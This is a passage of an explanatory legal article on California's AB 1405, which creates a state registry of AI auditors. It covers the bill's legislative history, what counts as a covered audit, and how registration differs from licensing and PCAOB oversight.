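# California AB 1405: the state registry and conduct rules for AI auditors

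## What AB 1405 does and how it became law

Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) is a California law that creates a public registry of the people and firms that audit artificial intelligence (AI) and sets rules for how they work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, it also bars anyone outside the registry from selling audits of whether a company has in place the controls that California law requires for its AI. The law does not require any company to have such an audit, which is easy to miss in the early coverage, including CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

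### What a third-party audit is

An auditor checks something against stated requirements, gathers evidence and writes a conclusion. In a financial audit, an accounting firm compares a company's accounts with the accounting rules, looks through invoices and bank records, and signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. An audit of an AI system has the same parts. The requirements might come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own published promises. The evidence might be test results, usage logs, design documents or interviews with staff.

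One rule an auditor might check comes from SB 1119, another California law of September 2026, which protects children who use companion chatbots. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use such a chatbot must by default cap a child's continuous session at one hour, and only a parent may change the setting. An auditor would ask whether new children's accounts start with the cap on, who at the company is responsible for it, whether a software update could switch it off, and whether anybody would notice. Most of those questions concern the company's routines rather than the model. Accountants call such routines internal controls, and AB 1405 is aimed at them.

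People have audited algorithms for decades, often from the outside. *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of a companion bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the example of the flight-booking program that American Airlines extended to other carriers in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first in every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president did not deny this during a congressional investigation, and called it the competitive reason for building the system. In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, rated Black people as higher risk than white people even after accounting for prior crimes, age and gender. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that an automatic cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones,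 and the company later confirmed it.

Examining outputs was enough to expose the problem with the cropping tool, but the committee's staff doubted that it would be enough for more complex systems. Anyone can check a calculator's sums, but an outsider can hardly work out how much weight an admissions program gives to essays, grades and extracurricular activities. An auditor with access to the company can also examine its documents and controls.

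Companies also check their own systems. Their staff know the product, can see all of it and can test it before release. But they answer to managers who want the product to sell, and a customer or an official can't easily tell a thorough internal review from a cursory one. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither built the system nor earns money from its success. This separation is imperfect, because the auditee (the company whose system or controls the auditor examines) usually pays the auditor.

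A hospital buying a diagnostic tool, for example, cannot inspect its inner workings, and the seller may treat the design as a trade secret. An outside auditor's report gives the hospital some evidence about the tool, and if auditors use the same standards, the hospital can compare sellers. Outside audits appeal to regulators partly because the state has limited resources and expertise to do its own, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, points out. The analysis adds that audits create a record of whether a company took reasonable care, which matters when a court decides who is liable for harm.

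This reasoning is about what audits should achieve, and little measurement supports it. Assembly staff cited a 2024 survey of more than 1,800 companies by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 91% of business leaders thought regular audits were the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. The survey measured executives' opinions, and KPMG sells audits. There is better evidence of demand in a report by CIO Dive, a trade publication, which said after the signing that many companies already voluntarily pay outside firms to audit their AI. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the publication that audits could ease some of the risk companies feel in developing AI.

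### The law in outline

The enacted text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a record of the bill's drafts, votes and staff analyses. By 1 January 2029, California's Government Operations Agency ("the agency") must open an online registry of AI auditors, set annual fees no higher than the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and give the public a way to report misconduct. From the same date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that are put in place for an AI system or model and are necessary for compliance with California law. Registered auditors must disclose their credentials and procedures, remain independent of the auditee, use competent people, give the auditee a written report and keep their records for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can meet several of these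 duties by following their profession's rules. The agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry after notice and a chance to correct the problem, refer cases to the Attorney General and write further regulations. A companion law signed the same day, SB 813, has the agency designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk.

### SB 53, the safety-framework law of 2025

A registered auditor needs some other California law to audit against. For the biggest AI developers, the obvious one is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

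In the framework, the developer must explain how it handles catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This includes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the danger, protects the model from theft, responds to safety incidents, and manages models that only its own staff use.

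SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and the report that accompanies a new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have required large developers to retain an independent auditor every year to assess whether they were following their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to whatever materials it reasonably needed, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. Legislators removed that clause before passage. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill as a whole.

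### From introduction to signature

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1405 on 21 February 2025. Her committee approved it 11 to 1 in April, and the Assembly passed it 62 to 4 on 2 June. Two Senate committees approved it in July, by votes of 11 to 1 and 11 to 2.

The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills. On 18 August 2025 the committee placed it on the suspense file, a list of expensive bills that it considers together, and on 29 August it left the bill there. Cost is the likely reason, though this is not documented. The agency estimated that building the website, staffing the programme and handling complaints would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Legislative sessions last two years, so the bill could still come back in 2026.

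It did, but the committee does not seem to have given its reasons. The best clue is an agreement between Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, which MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) dates to 17 June 2026. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from McNerney's office, announced that they were amending McNerney's SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 to fit together. At that stage, SB 813 would have produced voluntary safety standards for AI, and AB 1405 would have supplied the auditors to check systems against them.

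The agreement also made shelving AB 1405 more consequential. By July, SB 813 contained a clause that it would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. Holding AB 1405 on the suspense file for a second year would therefore have blocked SB 813 too, which the Senate had already passed 31 to 7.

Lawmakers outside California had also taken up AI auditing. The Illinois legislature voted in May 2026 to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and in June U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that included licensed AI auditors. The idea was clearly more familiar than it had been in August 2025, though this doesn't prove what changed the committee's mind.

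None of the policy committees that examined AB 1405 in 2025 voted on the text that became law. In July 2026, the local news site Livermore Vine (2026) reported that Bauer-Kahan could not yet amend the bill because it was still on the suspense file. The Appropriations Committee therefore released the July 2025 text on 13 August, by 5 votes to 2. The Senate substantially rewrote the bill on the floor on 25 August, moving the start from 2027 to 2029 and giving accountants a separate route, among other changes. On 30 August, the Senate passed the new version 29 to 10 and the Assembly accepted it 60 to 6.

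The bill reached Newsom's desk at 1 p.m. on 9 September, and he signed it that day, together with SB 813. "The concerns raised in recent incidents reinforce what California has long recognized," he said in a statement carried in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), and he called for meaningful safeguards. His office described the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent third-party AI audits. Whether they are the first depends on which laws count. The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state, alongside Connecticut and Virginia, with a law on independent verification of AI, and the Illinois governor had signed that state's audit mandate in July.

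### Supporters and opponents

In July 2025 the bill had three organisations behind it: Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and Transparency Coalition.ai. By the final votes there were nine. The newcomers were

- A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance audits
- Anthropic, the AI developer
- the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy
- Common Sense Media, a children's media group
- Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813
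- Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation.

Anthropic seems to have become involved very late, since Senate staff listed it on 27 August 2026 but not the day before. OpenAI is on neither list, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the company published a blog post supporting both laws on the day of the signing.

The same five trade groups opposed the bill in both years: the Business Software Alliance, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechCA and TechNet. CalMatters also lists the California Board of Accountancy, the state body that licenses accountants, as an opponent. Senate staff left the board out of their final list, perhaps because the August rewrite gave accountants special treatment, though this is a guess.

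### The missing mandate and the first months

When the Assembly took its last vote on AB 1405, its staff told members that several bills had proposed independent third-party audits of AI, but "no such requirement has yet been enacted in California." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had counted these bills in July. Besides SB 53, two bills had lost their audit clauses: SB 243 on companion chatbots, which became law without one, and SB 503 on bias in health care AI, which was still pending. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064, a chatbot bill that had contained an audit clause in an earlier version. AB 1018, which would require audits of automated systems that make consequential decisions about people, was awaiting a Senate vote.

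The finding was out of date within two weeks, because on 10 September, the day after signing AB 1405, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to submit to independent child safety audits. Its definition of those audits closely follows the wording of AB 1405, and auditors must again assess "internal controls, processes, and systems". The main child-safety duties that the auditors will check begin on 1 July 2027, eighteen months before the registry has to open. Further mandates may follow. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported in December on the Assure Act, which is so far only a bill.

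By early December 2026 the agency does not appear to have announced a fee, a draft regulation or a registration form for the registry, though it could well have begun preparing without public notice. AB 1405 sets no milestones between the signing and 2029, and it appropriates no money. The agency cannot collect registration fees until the registry exists, so it will need start-up funds from a later state budget.

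## Which audits and which auditors the law covers

The agency will have to work out who must register before it can design a registration form. AB 1405 bars unregistered persons from only one activity, the covered AI audit, so the law's reach depends on what that term includes. The definition is one sentence long, and senators rewrote it five days before the final votes.

### What makes an audit a covered AI audit

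The enacted text on CalMatters defines an audit by what the auditor examines, namely "internal controls, processes, or systems" implemented for an AI system or model and "necessary for compliance with state law".

A control might be a manager's sign-off before a model's release, and a process might be a weekly review of complaints. "Systems" most naturally means supporting tools, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a log of incidents. An AI model is a system too, but the systems here have to be "implemented for" an AI system. An auditor who only measures how the model behaves isn't obviously examining any of these controls, processes or tools.

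The law does not define "audit". A consultancy could sell much the same work as a "readiness review" and argue that it needs no registration. A court would probably care more about the work than about its name, but nobody can be sure until a case comes up.

The law defines AI broadly, as any engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. This covers a bank's credit-scoring model as well as a chatbot, so an auditee could be a hospital or an insurer that has never built a model.

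The hardest word to interpret is "necessary". Some statutes specify the control a company must use. SB 1119's default one-hour cap on children's chatbot sessions is necessary under any reading, because an operator without it breaks the law. More often, a law requires a result and leaves the method to the company. SB 1119 doesn't require an operator to retest the cap after each software update, but an operator that never retests may break the law without noticing. If "necessary" covers only the controls that a law specifies, few audits qualify, and an auditor would have to check a company's routines one by one to learn whether it needed to register. If it covers any control that the company relies on to obey the law, nearly every compliance audit of AI in California qualifies. The wider meaning fits better with what Assembly staff told legislators before the last vote, which was that registered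 auditors would have to conduct "any audit conducted to assess compliance with state law".

"State law" seems to include both statutes and regulations, since auditors must give the agency a list of the "California laws or regulations" under which they conduct covered AI audits. The term isn't limited to laws about AI, so employment and consumer protection law count too. Audits against federal law, the European Union's AI Act or a private contract are not covered.

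### Who is an AI auditor

An AI auditor under AB 1405 can be an individual, a corporation or a partnership, as long as it does its assessments of AI "on behalf of a third party". People usually call the auditor the third party, but here the phrase seems to mean only that the auditor works for somebody else. That must include the auditee, because the law's reporting rules have the auditor deliver the findings to the auditee, and its independence rules allow reasonable payment for the audit. Taken strictly, the phrase could cover only work for somebody other than the auditor and the auditee, such as an investor who wants a start-up's model checked. But then a firm working for the developer itself would not be an AI auditor, and much of the law would have no purpose.

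The definitions of "AI auditor" and "covered AI audit" also don't fully match. An AI auditor is defined as assessing an AI system, but a covered AI audit is an assessment of the controls around one. A firm that reads procedures and interviews managers but never examines the model therefore conducts covered AI audits without meeting the definition of an AI auditor. SB 813's enacted text avoids this problem by defining an AI auditor as somebody who conducts a covered audit for a third party. The agency will probably read AB 1405 the same way, because the registry is open only to AI auditors and a literal reading would exclude firms that have to register.

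### How the scope changed in August 2026

The bill was much narrower for its first eighteen months. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, preserves the July 2025 draft in its entry *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. That draft defined a "covered audit" as an audit under a state statute that requires an independent third-party auditor to examine an AI system or model. The Assembly privacy committee's April 2025 analysis described these as audits "mandated by the legislature or regulations". Without such a mandate in another law, no audit would have been covered.

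The amendment of 25 August 2026 removed this dependence on other laws. The bill now covers audits that companies choose to buy as well as those they are required to have. Senators also deleted the words about an independent third-party auditor. The July 2025 draft required an "AI auditor" to register, but the enacted text bars any "person" from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering. An unregistered firm that advertises such audits in 2029 could therefore break the law even if it has no clients.

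The enacted definition is wider than the old one in some respects, but it might exclude some audits that the old one covered. Suppose a future statute requires outside auditors to measure how often a benefits agency's AI makes mistakes, without looking at the agency's controls. The old definition would have covered that audit because a statute required it. The enacted one might not, because the auditor examines only the AI's results.

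The Legislature's records do not explain the change, but the motive was probably that a registry for mandatory audits would have been empty until another bill made audits mandatory. The Business Software Alliance objected that lawmakers were creating a "general-purpose auditor framework" before they had identified the problem it was meant to solve. The Senate staff analysis of 27 August includes the new definition but still describes the registry as preparation for audits "should such auditing be required by law in the future".

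### Checking a developer against its own safety framework

Suppose a large AI developer promises in its published SB 53 safety framework that a safety committee will review tests for dangerous capabilities before each release, that only named engineers may copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that staff will report serious incidents to the board within a day. In spring 2029, the developer hires an outside firm to check whether it keeps these promises. The firm reads the committee's minutes, goes through the access logs and compares dates. It finds that the developer released one model two days before the committee met.

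The committee's review, the access rule and the reporting rule are all controls or processes for an AI model, and SB 53 makes them legally necessary. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A company that breaks its own policy does not normally break the law, but a large developer must follow its framework, which it cannot do without the controls it promised. The firm is therefore conducting a covered AI audit and has to register. Under the July 2025 definition, it could have done the same work without registering, because SB 53 does not require developers to hire auditors.

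The developer partly decides how much there is to audit. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, from incident response to "internal governance practices", but the developer chooses what to promise on each. A vague framework gives the auditor little to check. The developer may also change a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so an auditor would need to work out which version applied on the day of each release.

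The firm might also tell the developer that its danger thresholds are too lax. That is harder to call an assessment of compliance, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds but not to set good ones. An unregistered firm could perhaps sell such advice, provided it did not address whether the developer had followed the framework.

A developer has some reason to buy the audit even without a mandate. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith. A clean audit would help show good faith. After reading the audit in the example, the developer could hardly claim in good faith that every release had followed the framework.

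### Staff who audit their own company

Many companies have internal audit teams, and from 2029 some of them will examine AI controls that California law requires. Read literally, the ban applies to these teams because it covers any "person". AB 1405 is in the Government Code, and section 17 of that code gives a general definition of "person" that includes companies.

The company could not solve this by registering, because its audit team works for the company and not for a third party, so it isn't an AI auditor. The team also could not meet the independence rules, which bar audits by anyone whose employment would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The company would have to stop checking its own compliance or pay outsiders to do it. This would be hard to reconcile with SB 53, which calls for large developers to have internal practices to ensure they carry out their frameworks.

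Legislators very probably did not intend to ban internal audits. The July 2025 draft could not have had this effect, since it covered only audits by an independent third party, and the problem looks like an accident of the August rewrite. A lawyer on the other side could point to SB 1119, which legislators passed a day after AB 1405. Its otherwise similar definition of a child safety audit, in the enacted text on GovBuddy, includes the words "independent third-party auditor", so legislators evidently knew how to exclude internal teams when they wanted to. Even so, a court would probably avoid reading AB 1405 as a ban on internal audits because the result would be so odd, and the agency could remove the doubt with a short regulation.

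The law is less clear about corporate groups. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so a parent company's audit team that examines the subsidiary's chatbot is arguably auditing a third party. The parent would then be an AI auditor, but it could never be independent of the subsidiary.

### Laboratories, certifiers and bias testers

Some laboratories test only what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. A laboratory that does this for a developer is an AI auditor, because it assesses an AI model on behalf of a third party. But it doesn't need to register, because it tests the model, not the developer's controls, and so isn't conducting a covered AI audit. SB 813 supports this distinction by allowing an independent verification organization (IVO) to register without auditing compliance with state law. An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated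 as expert in assessing AI risks.

It is less clear whether AB 1405 covers the same laboratory when it tests safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is a system the developer has put in place for a model, and it is necessary for compliance if the developer promises it in its SB 53 framework. A laboratory that tries to get past the filter and reports how often it succeeds has assessed such a system. AB 1405 has no exception for technical testing, but this work may not be an "audit". It looks more like a covered AI audit if the report concludes that the developer kept its promise than if it gives only success rates, as a test would.

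It is also unclear whether AB 1405 covers certifiers. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and a certifier checks whether a company has the policies, responsibilities and procedures that the standard requires. These are controls and processes, but the certifier compares them with the standard, not with California law. However, the same incident procedure may satisfy both. AB 1405 covers an audit of controls that are necessary for compliance with state law, and does not expressly require the auditor to compare them with that law. Read literally, this could include the certifier's work. The staff summary refers to audits conducted "to assess compliance with state law", which suggests that the auditor's purpose matters, and a certifier that does not consider California law would have nothing to put on its list of California laws. But if a developer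 promises in its framework to keep the certificate, the certifier's work becomes part of how the developer complies with SB 53, which strengthens the argument for registration.

A market for audits of hiring software already exists, largely because of a law that New York City passed in 2021. The Assembly's April 2025 analysis names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl as examples of firms in this market. AB 1405 doesn't cover an audit that a company needs only for New York City's law, since that is not California law. Suppose a California employer asks such a firm whether the employer's software rejects women more often than men. The firm compares rejection rates, which measures results, so it probably doesn't need to register. If the employer also asks whether its routines for catching discrimination are adequate, the firm is examining controls. California bans discrimination in hiring but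 doesn't prescribe most of these routines, so whether AB 1405 covers this part of the audit depends on how strictly one reads "necessary".

A check on dismissals would be easier to classify. The No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, was written to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale. An employer that uses such systems needs some process for bringing in a human, and an outside audit of that process would be a covered AI audit.

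### Auditors abroad, nonprofits and universities

AB 1405 has no geographical limit. Whether an audit is covered depends on which law the controls are meant to comply with. A London firm that checks a San Francisco developer's SB 53 controls has to register, because it is selling a covered AI audit to a Californian customer. It could register from London, since applicants must supply business contact details but do not need an office in the state. A San Francisco firm does not have to register to check compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

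It is less certain whether AB 1405 applies when the London firm audits a Paris company with a companion chatbot that Californian children use. SB 1119 applies to anyone who makes such a chatbot available to a user in the state, so the Paris company needs its controls to comply with California law. But all the auditing happens in Europe. Californian courts generally presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct wholly outside the state, and nothing in AB 1405 clearly overrides that presumption. On the other hand, if the law did not cover audits done outside the state, an auditor could easily avoid the registry by working in Nevada.

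The companion law, SB 813, makes it unclear whether nonprofits and universities count as AI auditors under AB 1405. SB 813's definition of an AI auditor includes "academic institution" and "nonprofit" alongside persons, partnerships and corporations, but AB 1405's definition omits both terms. When a word appears in only one of two linked laws, courts sometimes infer that legislators intended the difference. Here, that inference would have the odd effect that a nonprofit that isn't an AI auditor could not register but would still be subject to the ban as a "person". It could then never conduct a covered AI audit, even after the agency had designated it as an expert under SB 813. The omission may not matter much in practice, because most American nonprofits and private universities are corporations, as is the body that governs the University of California, though an unincorporated research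 group would be at greater risk of exclusion.

### Audits that earlier rules already require

AB 1405 also protects audits required by earlier statutes or regulations, but not voluntary audits. Nothing in it may "impede, delay, or otherwise affect the conduct of any audit" required by another statute or regulation that became operative before AB 1405's "effective dates".

In the July 2025 draft, this clause was temporary. It would have expired on 1 January 2027, the day auditors had to start enrolling, so it was apparently meant to stop anyone from postponing a required audit until enrolment opened. In August 2026 senators deleted the expiry date. The clause now looks like a permanent exemption, because an obligation to use a registered auditor would "affect the conduct" of an audit. It could still be read as only preventing delay, but then it would have little effect after 2029.

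The clearest beneficiaries are companies that need cybersecurity audits under California's privacy rules. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They apply to businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant risk. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* lists three kinds: those that earn at least half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, those that process the information of more than 250,000 consumers or households, and those that process sensitive information about more than 50,000 consumers. Each must have a yearly audit and certify it to the privacy agency. The first deadline depends on revenue, and Wilson Elser's *California’s CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules*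 gives the year each first audit covers.

| Annual gross revenue | Year that the first audit covers | First audit and certification due |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 2028 | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 2029 | 1 April 2030 |

Most of this work has nothing to do with AI. But if a company's customer-service chatbot can open customers' accounts, the auditor will want to know who controls that access, and that part of the audit fits AB 1405's definition. The privacy rules allow an internal auditor who is qualified and independent and reports to a manager not directly responsible for cybersecurity, but an internal auditor probably could not register under AB 1405. The clause resolves this conflict in favour of the privacy rules because they were operative before any date in AB 1405. Small businesses should benefit too, even though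 their first audits are not due until 2030, because the clause depends on when the regulation became operative, not on when each business first has to act.

The risk assessments that the privacy agency requires are a separate duty (Skadden, *California’s Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements*, 2026). Since January 2026, a business has had to complete one before it starts a new kind of high-risk processing. For processing that was already under way, the deadline is 31 December 2027 (Alston & Bird, 2026). By 1 April 2028, the business must send the agency a summary and an attestation that it did the work. Oakland Privacy supported AB 1405 partly because it expected the registry to help companies find qualified auditors for these assessments. But a risk assessment is the business's own account of its risks, not an audit of its controls, so a consultant who helps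 write one does not need to register.

From 1 January 2027, the same regulations also set rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people. These rules do not require an audit, so the clause does not cover them. From 2029 a company could therefore use its own staff for the compulsory cybersecurity audit, but any outside firm it chose to hire to check its automated decisions against the privacy rules would have to register.

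A large developer might try to bring its SB 53 audits under the clause as well. SB 53 was operative before AB 1405 and requires developers to follow their frameworks. If a framework promises a yearly outside audit, the developer could argue that SB 53 requires the audit and that AB 1405 cannot affect who conducts it. This argument looks weak to the extent that the audit exists only because the developer chose to promise it, but the clause does not rule it out.

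Whether SB 1119's child safety audits will need registered auditors depends on what "effective dates" means. California statutes from 2026 normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but AB 1405's ban starts two years later. SB 1119's audit section becomes operative only if AB 1405 takes effect on or before 1 January 2027, so the two should start together. If the 2027 date counts, the audit requirement is not older than AB 1405, and operators will need registered auditors once the ban begins. If the 2029 date counts, the requirement is older, and child safety audits could be permanently exempt from the registry.

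The plural "dates" gives some support to 2029, since a statute normally has only one effective date. But SB 1119 points strongly to 2027. Legislators wrote two versions of its audit section. The version for use if AB 1405 failed has its own rules on auditors' independence and competence. The version that applies now that AB 1405 is law omits those rules, presumably because AB 1405 supplies its own. Exempting child safety auditors from AB 1405 would leave them with almost no independence rules beyond the word "independent" in the definition.

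Even with 2027 as the date, some first audits can fall outside AB 1405's rules. Operators of chatbots already on the market must have their first audit by 1 January 2029, the day the ban on unregistered auditors begins, although operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. An operator that finishes its audit before then can use an unregistered auditor, who would also not be bound by AB 1405's independence rules. The next audit is due two years later, unless a risky update forces an earlier one, and that auditor will have to register.

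## What registration means and how it differs from licensing and designation

For an auditor that falls under the ban, registering mostly means filing information about itself and paying an annual fee. The agency then issues the auditor a number and publishes the information. Nobody has to check beforehand whether the auditor knows how to audit an AI system.

### What auditors file and what the public sees

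The enacted text on CalMatters requires an auditor to give the agency

- its business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws or regulations under which it conducts covered AI audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in at most 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets.

The agency must put all of this online next to the auditor's registration number. An auditor doesn't have to disclose other information a buyer might want, such as its owners, its clients, its number of employees or whether a regulator has ever disciplined it. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the July 2025 draft would have required auditors to give their legal name, their physical address, the types of AI systems they audit and the names of the bodies that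 certified them. Legislators later dropped these requirements.

The list of laws replaced the types of AI systems, and it is probably less useful to a buyer. A hospital that wants an auditor who understands diagnostic imaging learns little from it, because a chatbot specialist might list the same statutes. New firms will also have no laws from past covered audits to list, because from 2029 nobody may conduct a covered AI audit before registering. The agency will presumably accept the laws the firm plans to audit against.

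Registered auditors must show their number "clearly and conspicuously" on all advertising for covered AI audits, so that customers can look them up. The agency must state prominently on its website that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state, but the advertisements don't need to carry that notice. A buyer who sees a California registration number under a firm's logo could easily assume that the state has examined the firm, and would find out otherwise only by visiting the registry. The agency could probably fix this with a regulation requiring the notice in advertisements too.

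If an auditor makes a change that leaves its published information materially inaccurate or incomplete, it has 90 days to send an update. If a firm loses an accreditation on 1 March, for example, the registry could still show it until 30 May. On a strict reading, the duty might not apply to that loss at all, because the 90 days run from the auditor "making any change" and the accreditation body made this one. The agency will very likely read the duty more broadly.

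The agency must set annual fees and review them periodically. The enacted text doesn't explicitly require auditors to pay the fee, though the July 2025 draft did. This omission is unlikely to be read as making registration free, but the agency will have to decide what happens to a firm that stops paying. Registration also doesn't require annual renewal, so an auditor whose details don't change may never have to file anything again.

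### Registration, licensing, accreditation and designation

AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to pass an examination, have a minimum amount of experience or undergo an inspection before they start work. A new firm could register with a website, a phone number and a plausible operating procedure. The law requires the firm to use competent people on each audit, but the agency would normally learn of a violation only if somebody complained. The law also doesn't explicitly give the agency power to refuse a complete application.

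Trade groups that opposed the bill objected in 2025 to its "lack of meaningful professional requirements", according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations. The criticism was fair, although the groups had an interest in making the bill look unready. The August 2026 rewrite did not add any entry requirements.

*Registration* means putting oneself on an official list, usually by filing information. *Licensing* means getting the state's permission to do a kind of work after proving one is qualified. California's accountants, for example, must meet education requirements, pass a national exam and gain supervised experience. *Accreditation* is a formal finding that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify others. The accreditor, often a private body, compares the organisation with a published standard and may watch its staff at work. *Designation* means that a government chooses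 particular organisations for a role or title, based on criteria it has set.

| Term | What the body in charge checks first | Can others do the work without it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Usually just whether the filing is complete | Depends on the law | AB 1405's registry |
| Licensing | Education, examinations, experience | No | Accountants in California |
| Accreditation | Competence and procedures | Usually | Firms that certify companies to ISO standards |
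| Designation | Criteria for the role | Yes, but without the title | IVOs under SB 813 |

AB 1405 is unusual in that an auditor must be on the registry to work, as with a licence, but doesn't have to prove anything to register. An auditor may list an accreditation but doesn't need one.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, would license AI auditors, which it calls IVOs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a federal centre would set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, license them, review the results of their audits, and suspend or revoke licences. Large AI developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. SB 813 also calls its auditors IVOs, but California would designate them, and no developer would have to hire one.

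### Why registration means more at the PCAOB

Registration can be more demanding than it is under AB 1405. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to regulate the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB also calls its entry step registration, and, as under AB 1405, an unregistered firm may not do the audits that the law covers.

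The application under the Act is more demanding, though. A firm must name its listed clients, state the fees it received from them, describe its quality controls and disclose criminal, civil and disciplinary proceedings about its audits. It must also agree to provide documents and testimony when the board asks. The board can reject the application.

The bigger difference comes after registration, when the board inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors review the working papers from some of the firm's recent audits to see whether the evidence supports the opinion. PCAOB staff reported in 2024 that in about 46% of the audits they had reviewed the year before, the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably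 lower. Still, these were registered firms working under detailed standards in a mature profession, and there is no obvious reason to expect better from a new one.

The PCAOB doesn't examine individual auditors at entry either. It can rely on state licences for that, and on its inspections to catch bad work later. AB 1405 has neither safeguard for auditors who are not accountants. The agency may investigate "upon receiving a report" of a violation, but the law doesn't set up routine inspections. An auditor whose clients like lenient audits could work for years without the agency reading any of its audit reports.

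### What the agency could add by regulation

The agency has some room to make registration stricter but isn't required to. It may adopt regulations that are "reasonably necessary" to carry out the law, and registered auditors must follow any further professional standards it adopts on independence, objectivity, integrity, competence or conduct.

The agency could probably use a competence standard to require everyone who leads a covered AI audit to pass an examination. A firm would register first, and its staff could not lead audits until they had passed. The agency is less likely to have the power to refuse a firm registration until somebody there has passed, because the competence standards bind auditors who have already registered, and the law lists what applicants must file without mentioning qualifications. If the agency tried, a court might well conclude that it had turned a registry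 into a licensing scheme that legislators never voted for. This limit matters less than it sounds, because a registered auditor who can't work is in much the same position as one who was refused registration.

The examination would have a large gap, however. When licensed accountants follow their profession's rules on attestation or assurance work, AB 1405 treats them as meeting all of its independence and competence standards, including any that the agency adds. An accounting firm with no AI expertise could therefore argue that the examination doesn't apply to it, although its profession's rules also require competence.

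Routine inspections would be harder to introduce. Under the law, the agency's power to investigate depends on a report of a violation, so a regulation requiring an inspection of every firm every three years would be open to challenge. The agency might achieve some of the same oversight by requiring auditors to have another firm review a sample of their work, which it could present as a professional standard.

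California's Administrative Procedure Act requires public notice and at least 45 days for comments before an agency adopts a regulation, and agencies usually consult for months before giving notice. To have a competence standard in place when the registry opens, the agency should probably publish a proposal by early 2028.

### How SB 813 lost its protection in court

The state plans to vet some AI auditors through SB 813, but only those that apply. SB 813 changed even more than AB 1405 did. Its first version would have required occupational therapists to keep client records for ten years instead of seven, according to the bill record on CalMatters. By April 2025, legislators had replaced the entire text with a plan for AI.

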